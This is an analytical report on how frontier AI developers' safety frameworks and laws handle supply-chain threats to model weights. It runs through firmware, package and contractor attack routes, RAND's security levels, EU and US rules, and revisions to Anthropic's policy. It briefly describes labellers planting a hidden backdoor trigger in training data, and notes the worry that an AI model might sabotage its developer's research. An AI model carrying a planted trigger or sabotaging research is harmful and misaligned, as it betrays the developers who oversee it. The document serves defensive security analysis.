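# Supply-Chain Security in Frontier AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

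## What a frontier AI developer buys and how a supplier can be used against it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2023 such companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they assess severe risks from their models and which safeguards they apply. The frameworks have different titles and change often. Anthropic (2026), for example, lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

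The frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and names capabilities that would make such harm more likely. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. From that point OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release and, while the model is still in development, a list of security controls, one of which covers suppliers.

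The security controls mainly protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) compare the cost of training a model with the cost of using a stolen one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while they estimated that generating about 750 words with a trained model cost less than half a cent. These prices are old, but the gap between them explains why a thief would want the weights. A thief also avoids the developer's filters, usage monitoring and account bans, which all run on the developer's own servers, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly,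 and cite press reports on models from Meta and Mistral.

A developer's supply chain is everything it gets from others to build and run its models, roughly divided into hardware, software, services and the work of outside people. RAND has collected real attacks through suppliers of all four kinds. These cases are good evidence that such attacks work, but not of how often they happen, and most of the victims were not AI companies.

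The phrase "supply chain risk" also has a second meaning. In US government procurement it denotes a supplier that the government distrusts, and in March 2026 the government applied the label to Anthropic under two statutes, after the company insisted on contractual limits to the government's use of its models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recounts that Anthropic defeated one designation in a California court in August and lost its challenge to the other before a federal appeals court in September. One statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and the other sabotage by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported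 on 18 November that the government opposes the request. The dispute concerns Anthropic's role as a supplier and does not involve the companies it buys from.

### Hardware

Developers train and run models on accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do many of a neural network's calculations at once. The accelerators sit in servers alongside ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Many of these parts carry firmware, low-level software that starts before the operating system and runs beneath it. Staff work on laptops, which security teams call endpoints.

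Suppose an intelligence service breaks into a company that makes server boards and steals the key used to sign the company's firmware updates. It can now write a malicious update that the boards will accept as genuine. A cloud provider installs the update during routine maintenance. The attacker's code then runs underneath the operating system, where ordinary monitoring software has trouble detecting it. On a server without further protection, the code can read the model weights from memory when the machine decrypts them for use. The attacker still has to move terabytes out of the data centre, which takes time and shows up in network traffic. But the attacker can wait, because malicious firmware can survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

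Parts of this route have precedents. A breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte revealed firmware vulnerabilities that, according to RAND, put millions of data-centre servers at risk. Such exposure is weaker evidence than a known theft. RAND also lists alleged Chinese tampering with the hardware of leading US companies. The firmest example is older. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it to read the classified traffic of dozens of countries for decades. This shows that a supplier can work for a spy agency, although cipher machines are very different from GPU servers.

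In January 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw that let one program read data another had left in memory, possibly including model weights. Attacking a laptop takes less sophistication. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip gives an attacker remote control of the device it is plugged into.

### Software

Third-party code makes up a large part of most organisations' software, often the majority. Much of it is open source, which engineers download from public indexes as ready-made packages. A package that the developer's own software relies on is called a dependency, and it usually has dependencies of its own. The build tools that turn source code into running programs also come from outside.

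An attacker could steal the password of a volunteer who maintains an obscure software package and publish a new version with a few extra lines of code. If an automated build at the AI developer downloads that version overnight, the added code can search the machine for access keys and send them to the attacker. By morning, the attacker can log in to the developer's cloud account as if they worked there. How close this brings them to the model weights depends on what the stolen keys give access to.

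Attackers similarly compromised prerelease builds of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. They put a malicious package on PyPI, the public index for Python packages, and it took the place of a PyTorch dependency called torchtriton. According to RAND, it extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. In 2018 someone added Bitcoin-stealing code to a popular JavaScript package, and nobody noticed for nearly two months, during which users downloaded the package 8 million times. The same kind of attack reached AI developers through TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, as the section on incidents describes.

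Statistics on open-source risk need careful reading because they tend to mix sabotage with honest mistakes. RAND cites an industry report in which 48 percent of open-source codebases contained at least one known high-risk vulnerability. That figure covers known weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and excludes planted code and undiscovered vulnerabilities.

### Services

Developers rent much of their computing from cloud providers, so model weights are often stored on machines another company owns. Other firms handle staff logins, record how customers use a product, or test models before release. Some of these suppliers could do far more damage than others. An analytics firm may hold customers' names and email addresses but nothing that would help anyone copy a model. An identity provider, which checks who is logging in, controls access to almost every internal system.

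An attacker could therefore plausibly reach an AI developer through its identity provider, and could start with one of that provider's own suppliers. The attacker takes over the account of a help-desk worker at a firm the identity provider hired. They use the account's support tools to reset an engineer's login at the AI developer, enrol their own phone as the second factor, and look through the systems the engineer can use. The 2022 breach of Okta, an identity provider, began this way, through an outside vendor with access to Okta's systems. According to RAND, the intruders, a group called Lapsus$, could reach 366 companies from there. In such a case, the AI developer has no contract with the firm where the attack began and may never have heard of it.

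An attacker who compromises a cloud provider can also reach many of its customers at once. In the Storm-0558 attack, intruders obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key, used it to forge login tokens, and got into the email accounts of dozens of organisations without needing any of those customers to make a mistake.

Outside evaluators may need access to an unreleased model, sometimes with safeguards switched off. An attacker who steals an evaluator's login can use that model until someone notices, without stealing the weights.

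### People

Contractors write code, label training data, staff help desks and repair air conditioning. An attacker may steal a contractor's login, bribe the contractor, or get their own person hired. Login theft is the best documented of these. Intruders based in China used a subcontractor's credential to enter the US Office of Personnel Management and took tens of millions of records from background checks on government staff. A contractor who maintains an AI developer's training cluster would be a similar target, and an attacker using that contractor's account may need only a few more steps to reach the model weights.

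Attackers can also exploit a supplier's physical access to a site. RAND cites press reports that the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme attacked five vendors and used several front companies to get one mechanic with a USB stick into the enrichment plant at Natanz. Attackers stole the financial data of 110 million customers of the retailer Target after getting in through its heating and ventilation system. RAND adds that national security experts believe low-tech building infrastructure in general is full of such vulnerabilities.

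Data labellers could also be used against a developer, because their work helps determine what a model learns. Someone inside a labelling firm could mark harmful answers as good whenever a rare phrase appears, hoping that the finished model will misbehave when its input contains that phrase. RAND lists data annotations among the things an attacker could compromise, but gives no real example of this happening.

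### Theft, tampering and loss of supply

These routes lead to quite different kinds of harm. Attackers can steal a model's weights, but they can also steal secrets that are much easier to carry, such as what a separate RAND report calls "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Nevo and colleagues point out that a model's architecture is so much smaller than its weights that an engineer could memorize it. Limits on outgoing data help protect terabytes of weights but do little to protect a secret that fits in an email.

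Tampering changes the model or the code around it. An attacker might plant a hidden trigger, weaken a filter, or alter the software that monitors for misuse. Nevo and colleagues mention that tampering with a model could also be a step towards stealing weights, if the developer relies on that model to spot malicious traffic.

Loss of supply often involves no intruder. A cloud region may fail, an export rule may stop a shipment of chips, or a vendor may drop the developer as a customer. The developer's secrets and model remain intact, but it cannot run the model.

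The frameworks mainly address theft. METR lists "Model Weight Security" as a common element of the policies and defines it as measures against access to weights by unauthorised actors. The RAND study of weights likewise leaves integrity and availability (whether a model is unaltered, and whether it keeps running) outside its scope, while calling them important. There is a rationale for omitting availability, since frameworks exist to prevent severe harm to the public and a chip shortage mostly harms the developer's own business. The thin treatment of tampering is harder to justify, because a sabotaged model in wide use could do damage on the scale the frameworks describe. OpenAI does cover tampering to some extent. It names "subversion by an adversary" among the reasons a model might cause severe harm on its own, and its security controls call for several people to approve changes to critical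 infrastructure.

Measures against one harm can make another worse. For example, using only a few well-vetted suppliers gives a thief fewer ways in but leaves the developer with fewer alternatives when one of them fails.

### Which control stops which step

Five technical terms recur in the frameworks and in the security literature, and each belongs to a particular point in an attack.

Chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item between the factory and the person who uses it. It should prevent someone from adding a chip to a laptop in transit or swapping the laptop for a compromised one. For this reason, Anthropic said in a non-binding October 2024 plan that it would buy employees' devices directly from vetted manufacturers. The record does not protect against flaws already present when a device leaves the factory, such as the Gigabyte vulnerabilities.

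Provenance is a verifiable record of where a piece of software or hardware came from and how it was built. For software, the builder typically signs a statement that names the source code and the build system, and the buyer's tools check the signature before installation. The same Anthropic plan mentions SLSA, a public framework with graded requirements for such records. Provenance should stop anyone from swapping a package between the author and the user, so it suits attacks like torchtriton, where a package had the expected name but came from the wrong source. It would have done little about the Bitcoin-stealing code of 2018, which reached users as part of the real package and so would have passed a provenance check.

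A software inventory lists every component and version that a developer uses, and automated scanning keeps it up to date. When a package is found to be unsafe, the security team can use the inventory to find every machine that runs it, though the inventory does not block the attack itself. Finding every affected machine is difficult. RAND reported in 2024 that 11 percent of Java codebases were still vulnerable to Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging component, long after a fix came out.

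Binary authorization makes a machine block any program that has not been approved. It acts late in the attack, when the malicious file has already reached a laptop and tries to start. It fails if the malicious code is inside an approved program, and a script run by an approved Python installation may also get through unless the rule covers scripts. Binary authorization is awkward to use on researchers' laptops because research consists largely of running new code.

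Attestation applies mainly to servers. A device produces a signed statement of which hardware and software it is running, and another machine checks the statement before trusting the device. A developer can keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to servers that pass the check. In the firmware attack described above, the server with the altered firmware would report a measurement that does not match the approved one, so it would not receive the key. This assumes that the measurement covers the firmware in question, that nobody has approved the malicious update by mistake, and that the attacker cannot extract the chip's signing key.

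An attacker with a subcontractor's stolen password, which was enough to breach the Office of Personnel Management, can get past all five because the device is genuine, the software is approved, and the login is valid. The developer then has to rely on limiting what any one account can reach. Anthropic's 2024 plan, for example, would end standing access to the weights, so that even an employee would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval each time.

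## What expert threat analysis recommends and what the law requires

Which of these controls a developer needs depends on the attackers it expects. Few criminals would spend months compromising server firmware to reach one company, but an intelligence service might. RAND's 2024 report on model weights tries to match protections to attackers, and its scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is used in much of the later debate.

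### From attack routes to security levels

The study relies mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, and fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The company staff knew how such companies operate, but they may also have had an interest in keeping the demands affordable, because companies like theirs would have to carry out the recommendations.

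RAND researchers compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the data centre. They included a method if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had been used in cases that remain secret. Three of the methods count as supply chain attacks. They exploit the services and equipment a company uses (including printers and wiring), the outside code it builds into its own software, or the vendors who can see its data. RAND lists deliberate sabotage of machine-learning components separately, and suggests that it may take less hacking skill than other supply chain attacks because AI software security is lax.

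The experts then estimated how likely each kind of attacker is to succeed with each route, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps may remain.

For the firmware attack in the previous section, the relevant score is for stealing a secret such as a firmware-signing key. It is 2 for a crime syndicate and 3 for a top-priority state operation, which means the state has a 40 to 60 percent chance of success. Bribing or persuading an insider scores 4 for the syndicate. On these estimates, a developer worried about criminals should probably examine its contractors before its hardware.

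The researchers turned scores into recommendations by placing each measure at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route that measure blocks. They then adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures for suppliers and software | Measures for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
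| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it | Use recent devices that can block malicious code at start-up |
| SL2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Have the security team review every new vendor | Track every device on the network |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate with ten experts, several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Keep a software inventory; require suppliers with sensitive access to match the developer's own security | Buy only from reviewed makers and avoid those accused of espionage |
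| SL4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Allow only approved applications; require SLSA Level 3 for all software | Audit the source code of all hardware; verify each device before it joins the network |
| SL5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Build software in-house or take it from an extremely reliable source | Build hardware in-house or buy from makers that, for example, national security agencies recommend |

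The supplier measures become much harder to meet at SL3. A vendor review can consist of a questionnaire, but SL3 requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the developer itself. Read literally, this includes the identity provider and the firm that runs its help desk. A developer can write such a condition into a contract with a small labelling company, but it has much less leverage over a large cloud provider or the maker of most of its accelerators. At this level, RAND also recommends barring third-party services from accessing the weights and keeping the machines that store them separate from those of other cloud customers.

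RAND's recommendations for SL4 conflict with how developers work today. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies, which means a developer would have to invest heavily in securing them or build its own. It calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap in hardware auditing, and suspects that standard cloud services cannot isolate the weights well enough. It also recommends confidential computing, which shields data from the rest of the machine by processing it in a protected area of the chip. The experts overwhelmingly supported this, although the GPU versions available in 2024 did not protect against someone with physical access.

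RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected that it would take help from the national security community.

All of this is expert judgement. The researchers describe each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. Opinions varied widely on supply chain attacks in particular, and experts agreed less about strong attackers than about weak ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

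The report's claims about attacks are better supported than its claims about defences. The researchers disregarded any expert who called an attack infeasible for a type of attacker that had already carried it out. They had no comparable check on the security measures. Nobody compared companies that review their vendors with companies that do not, so the claim that a given set of controls will stop a given attacker remains untested. RAND says that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

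### Later work on SL5

Several groups have since tried to work out how a developer could achieve SL5 in practice. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed a national programme to reach it and listed hardware security first among the programme's needs. The proposal also covers malicious modification and sabotage, which the 2024 report left out.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group that is drafting a technical roadmap and a standard. Its more than 50 participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip providers. Chip providers matter here because developers cannot implement many of the hardware measures themselves. For example, a company that rents GPUs cannot add a security feature to them afterwards.

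The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay on existing controls from NIST, the US standards agency, so it sets out only what SL5 adds or changes. For the hardware supply chain, it refers to NIST SP 800-161, a guide to supplier risk. It concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing facilities and procuring hardware, on the reasoning that a developer that wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start now. This argument is convincing even if one doubts some of the individual controls, because nobody can redesign an accelerator in the weeks after a dangerous capability appears. But the standard is still a design, and it gives little indication of how secure a finished facility would be.

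### The general standards that developers cite

Most of the supply-chain standards that developers cite come from ordinary corporate security. These standards differ in scope and in whether an outsider checks compliance.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades software provenance records. At Build Level 1, the record exists and helps with mistakes, but it is easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a buyer can detect changes made after the build. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps a software author controls. An attacker who has taken over one project's build should then be unable to forge its record or interfere with another project.

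RAND points out that a package can meet even SLSA Level 3 while relying on dependencies that do not, so a developer has to check the whole dependency tree separately. Like any provenance check, SLSA's build levels also miss malicious code in the genuine source. A separate SLSA track for source code has since narrowed that gap.

NIST SP 800-218, the Secure Software Development Framework, is broader and less exact. It sets out practices for preparing an organisation, protecting its code, producing secure software and responding to vulnerabilities. It recommends that organisations give third-party suppliers their security requirements and keep provenance data for the components of each release. RAND places it at SL2. Its companion, SP 800-218A, adapts these practices to generative AI. Neither document defines a minimum level of compliance, so a company that says it follows the framework may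 have done a lot or little.

NIST SP 800-161 directly addresses supplier risks, including counterfeit parts, tampering, malicious functions and poor manufacturing. It explains how to assess suppliers, write security requirements into contracts and monitor the risk afterwards. It is the closest of these documents to a full procurement control because it covers goods and services from selection to disposal. It is guidance, and NIST does not certify compliance with it.

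An organisation can be certified against ISO 27001, which sets requirements for an information security management system, the procedures an organisation uses to identify its risks and decide what to do about them. Its annex includes controls on supplier relationships, supplier contracts, the technology supply chain and cloud services. The organisation chooses which controls apply and must justify any it leaves out. An auditor from a certification body checks that the system exists and works as described. The certificate may cover only part of the company, so a reader has to check its scope before concluding anything about the training cluster.

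SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls, using criteria from the American accounting profession. One of the criteria concerns risks from vendors and business partners. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. The company may exclude a supplier's controls from the report, and often excludes those of its cloud provider. A company can therefore have a clean SOC 2 report even if the auditor did not examine the data centre where its model weights are stored.

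ISO 27001 and SOC 2 grew out of business customers' need to know that a vendor will protect their data, and were never meant to certify resistance to a foreign intelligence service. Governments have begun to publish more specific advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), with agencies including the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, issued voluntary guidance that treats training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as parts of one AI supply chain.

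### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not define "adequate".

A Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code is voluntary and was released on 10 July 2025. A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act by other means. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. They warned that the Act's threshold, training with more than 10^25 calculations, could soon cover hundreds of models.

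The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to adopt a safety framework containing "a high-level description" of the safety and security measures they would need at each tier of risk. They must keep the framework up to date, and each update must include a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. Because the description only has to be high-level, a company could cover its whole supply chain in one sentence.

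The chapter's security commitment repeats the language of the Act. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes it as requiring "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, explains that the appropriate measures depend on a "Security Goal", which the developer sets by naming the attackers it means to stop. The developer must at least consider insiders and non-state outside attackers, which roughly corresponds to SL3.

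An appendix lists the measures under five headings: general security, protection of unreleased weights, hardening of the interfaces to those weights, insider threats, and security assurance. None of the headings concerns suppliers. The appendix covers hardware mainly as a way to protect the weights, for example by keeping encryption keys in a security chip and, where appropriate, using confidential computing. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A company could follow the appendix closely and still have no rule on where its servers come from, although a court or regulator might decide that "adequate" protection of infrastructure includes having such a rule.

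Signatories also have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to the law firm BCLP, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A theft through a supplier would presumably have to be reported like any other, which could give regulators a record of such attacks that does not exist today.

### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect the weights of unreleased models against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers tampering as well as theft, and "external parties" could include a supplier's staff, but this provision doesn't mention suppliers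 or hardware. The law also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so a framework can draw on NIST and ISO documents.

A developer that breaks its own published framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives specific promises some force, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. For example, buying laptops from an unvetted manufacturer would violate a promise to buy them only from vetted ones, but it is hard to say what would violate a promise to "manage supplier risk appropriately".

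New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", including against sophisticated attackers. "Physical" protections could extend to hardware, but the quoted wording includes no requirements for buying hardware or vetting its suppliers. Later amendments brought the act close to California's model, requiring a published framework but setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

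Illinois SB 315 adds audits from 2028. How much they reveal about suppliers will depend on the standard auditors use. If auditors check only whether a developer follows its own framework, and that framework doesn't cover procurement, they will have no procurement commitments to test.

Federal procurement law may address the supply chain more directly. Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* describes section 1513 of the annual defence act for 2026 as a set of security rules for AI procurement that covers counterfeit parts, tampering, and the hardware and firmware that AI runs on. Eclypsium sells products to meet these rules, so it has an interest in a strict reading. The rules would apply only to what a developer sells to the military, leaving its other models to the state laws.

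## What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to in writing

California law holds developers to the frameworks they publish, so the wording of a supplier commitment and the document it appears in both matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have each made written commitments on suppliers and hardware. Anthropic's no longer appear in its policy, and OpenAI's are in a voluntary document, separate from the one it wrote to comply with the law.

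### Anthropic's lifecycle criterion

For its first two and a half years, Anthropic's policy relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied the ASL-2 Security Standard to every model as a baseline. The standard required Anthropic to review the security of its vendors and suppliers regularly, which is roughly what RAND recommends at SL2. Overall, it aimed only for a system that could "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers".

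The stricter ASL-3 Security Standard contained a "lifecycle security" criterion, which required Anthropic to secure the systems and software it used to develop models, keep compromised components out, and use only trusted code and hardware. Anthropic expected to do this through software inventory, supply chain security, artifact integrity (checks that a file has not changed since it was built), binary authorization, hardware procurement and a secure process for developing research code. The wording seems to date from version 2.0 (October 2024), because the version 2.1 changelog lists no change to the criterion.

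Anthropic committed to the aim of the criterion, but not to the specific measures listed under it. It wrote that it would "need to satisfy" the criteria, but introduced the measures with "We expect this will include". It could have dropped hardware procurement and still claimed to meet the criterion, as long as it had some other reason to trust its hardware. The policy did not define "trusted". Anthropic made the policy flexible deliberately, explaining in the changelog for version 2.0 that it had made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt them as its understanding improved.

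The standard applied once a model could either significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below these thresholds, it had to act as if the model had crossed them. Anthropic also aimed to be close to meeting the standard by the time a model could do a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

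Triggers of this kind suit software better than hardware. A company can start scanning packages within weeks of a worrying test result, but by then it may have been using its servers for years. The criterion covered hardware already in use as well as new purchases, so Anthropic would have had to inspect or replace servers it could have chosen more carefully when buying them.

If Anthropic failed to meet the standard, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If these proved inadequate, Anthropic would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until it met the standard. Anthropic expected this to happen rarely, if ever.

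Anthropic judged for itself whether it met the standard. Staff wrote a report arguing that the safeguards were sufficient, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to accept it, and the board then received the report and the decision. An outside firm was to check about once a year whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, but this review excluded "substantive outcomes". The standard only required Anthropic to "develop plans" for security audits, though the plans were expected to include independent tests of whether the controls worked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached or was about to reach a threshold without equivalent protections.

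Approving a model under ASL-3 without any control over outside code or hardware would have clearly breached Anthropic's written commitments. It would have been much harder to call a superficial vendor review a breach, because Anthropic's leadership also decided how to interpret those commitments.

The standard also left out the attackers most likely to tamper with hardware. It covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It therefore covered a criminal who plants code in a popular open-source package, but not an intelligence service that steals a board maker's signing key to get into Anthropic's servers. Anthropic justified the exclusion by arguing that the models in question would not make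 the excluded attackers much more dangerous.

Under a separate criterion for rented machines, Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Whether it has done so for its cloud hosts is disputed (see the section on developers' reports).

### The plan of October 2024

Alongside version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic published a list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3. It called the descriptions "non-binding" and noted that many of the measures were already in place. The list is much more specific than the policy, especially about software.

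Anthropic would use automated scanning to list all the software components in its development and deployment. It would check third-party dependencies for known flaws and scan every incoming package, so that engineers could download only secure ones. Packages would need provenance metadata. Every endpoint would run only approved software, and anything staff wanted to install would go through a strict approval process. Outside testers would simulate sophisticated attacks, including a software supply-chain compromise.

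An auditor could test most of these promises. For example, one laptop that runs an unapproved program would show that binary authorization does not cover every endpoint. The provenance promise is less exact. Anthropic names SLSA as an example framework but does not specify a level, so even easily forged Level 1 records might satisfy it.

The "Hardware procurement" item is narrower than its title suggests. Anthropic would buy staff devices directly from vetted manufacturers, keep a list of approved hardware and peripherals, and give employees securely sourced peripherals. These measures defend well against the $180 USB cable with a hidden chip, but they do not cover servers, accelerators, network cards or their firmware.

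Anthropic may have stopped at employee devices because a company that rents servers does not choose who makes them. Such a company can still ask its cloud provider for evidence of where the servers came from. The plan includes regular audits of cloud environments, but they are meant to find configuration mistakes.

The plan is non-binding, so Anthropic could abandon any of these measures without breaching it. The plan is mainly useful as evidence of what Anthropic meant by "supply chain security" and "hardware procurement" in the policy.

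### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3. This minor revision amended a footnote and did not change the lifecycle criterion. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

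Anthropic argued that a biological catastrophe would probably require many people to have access to a model without safeguards. It said people were more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably bypasses safeguards, than through stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. Where models automate AI research, Anthropic's main worry was that the model itself might sabotage the company's work.

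The argument about biology is incomplete. If a thief publishes the weights, anyone can use the model without safeguards, and Anthropic cannot fix this the way it can fix a jailbreak. Few employees could carry out the theft, which makes it less likely but doesn't reduce the damage.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did not specify whether a supplier's staff count as insiders. This matters a lot for a skilled contractor acting alone, because the security standard excluded sophisticated insiders but covered most outside criminals. It makes no difference for a contractor recruited by a foreign intelligence service, because the standard excluded both insiders working for a state and state operations aimed at Anthropic.

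### The rewrite of 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy five times since version 2.2. The biggest change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but that one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone, as RAND had concluded about SL5. It also worried that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

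Anthropic dropped the lifecycle criterion when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 (2026) no longer has a section on the ASL-3 Security Standard, and version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains neither the criterion nor the old ASL-2 duty to review vendors. Version 3.4 was apparently still current in August, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the latest changes to the policy. Those changes concern capability thresholds, redactions and the review of reports, and none restores a supplier clause.

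Some of the underlying measures may still be in place. For models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which it says include "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic can change the details as long as the measures remain at least as robust. If it replaced a strict package check with a weaker one and added nothing to compensate, it would break this promise. But an outsider would struggle to prove it, because the policy does not list the controls and Anthropic could argue that its security had improved overall.

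Third-party software appears only in the recommendations to the industry. For the same class of models, Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates. Anthropic once used "opportunistic" to describe the attackers that the ASL-2 baseline should stop, so it seems to ask less of the industry than of itself on this point.

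For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Taken literally, this would include RAND's strict SL4 requirements for hardware and software. However, Anthropic does not specify these measures and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

The closest thing to a binding rule on existing controls covers the safeguards described in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with those descriptions or track and report noteworthy changes. For example, if a report described a check on server firmware, Anthropic would breach the rule by dropping the check without disclosing it. It could generally drop the check if it disclosed this in the next report, although it also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting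 changes do not significantly increase risk.

Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the competitor uses a significantly better one, and if Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. This could apply to supplier controls such as hardware checks, but only if the competitor reveals enough about them, and Anthropic would not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

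Anthropic says it no longer lists controls in advance because it has found such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It prefers to state which attackers a developer should address and what kind of argument the developer should make. This is reasonable for software tools, which change quickly, and a company could complete a fixed list yet miss a new kind of attack. It is less convincing for hardware, which a developer has to choose long before it can argue that a particular model is safe.

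Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written news item in Swedish, says the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The item also mentions criticism of the race towards AI that can build itself, so the activated part may be the threshold for automated AI research. If so, Anthropic would have to get an outside review of any Risk Report it had significantly redacted. The reviewers could examine security measures hidden from the public, but the policy would still not require any particular supplier control.

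### Anthropic's Roadmap and its compliance framework

The 2026 policy refers to two other documents that could contain supplier commitments. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets what it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and policy. Missing a goal does not breach the 2026 policy, but Anthropic must report it.

Neither the security goals highlighted in Anthropic's February announcement nor the summary in version 3.4 includes a rule on choosing suppliers or buying hardware. One goal is to launch research projects on unusual ways to stop the best-resourced attackers, which might lead to better hardware security. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched these projects and set more detailed goals for each. Another goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to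 search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. This might reveal misuse of a contractor's account.

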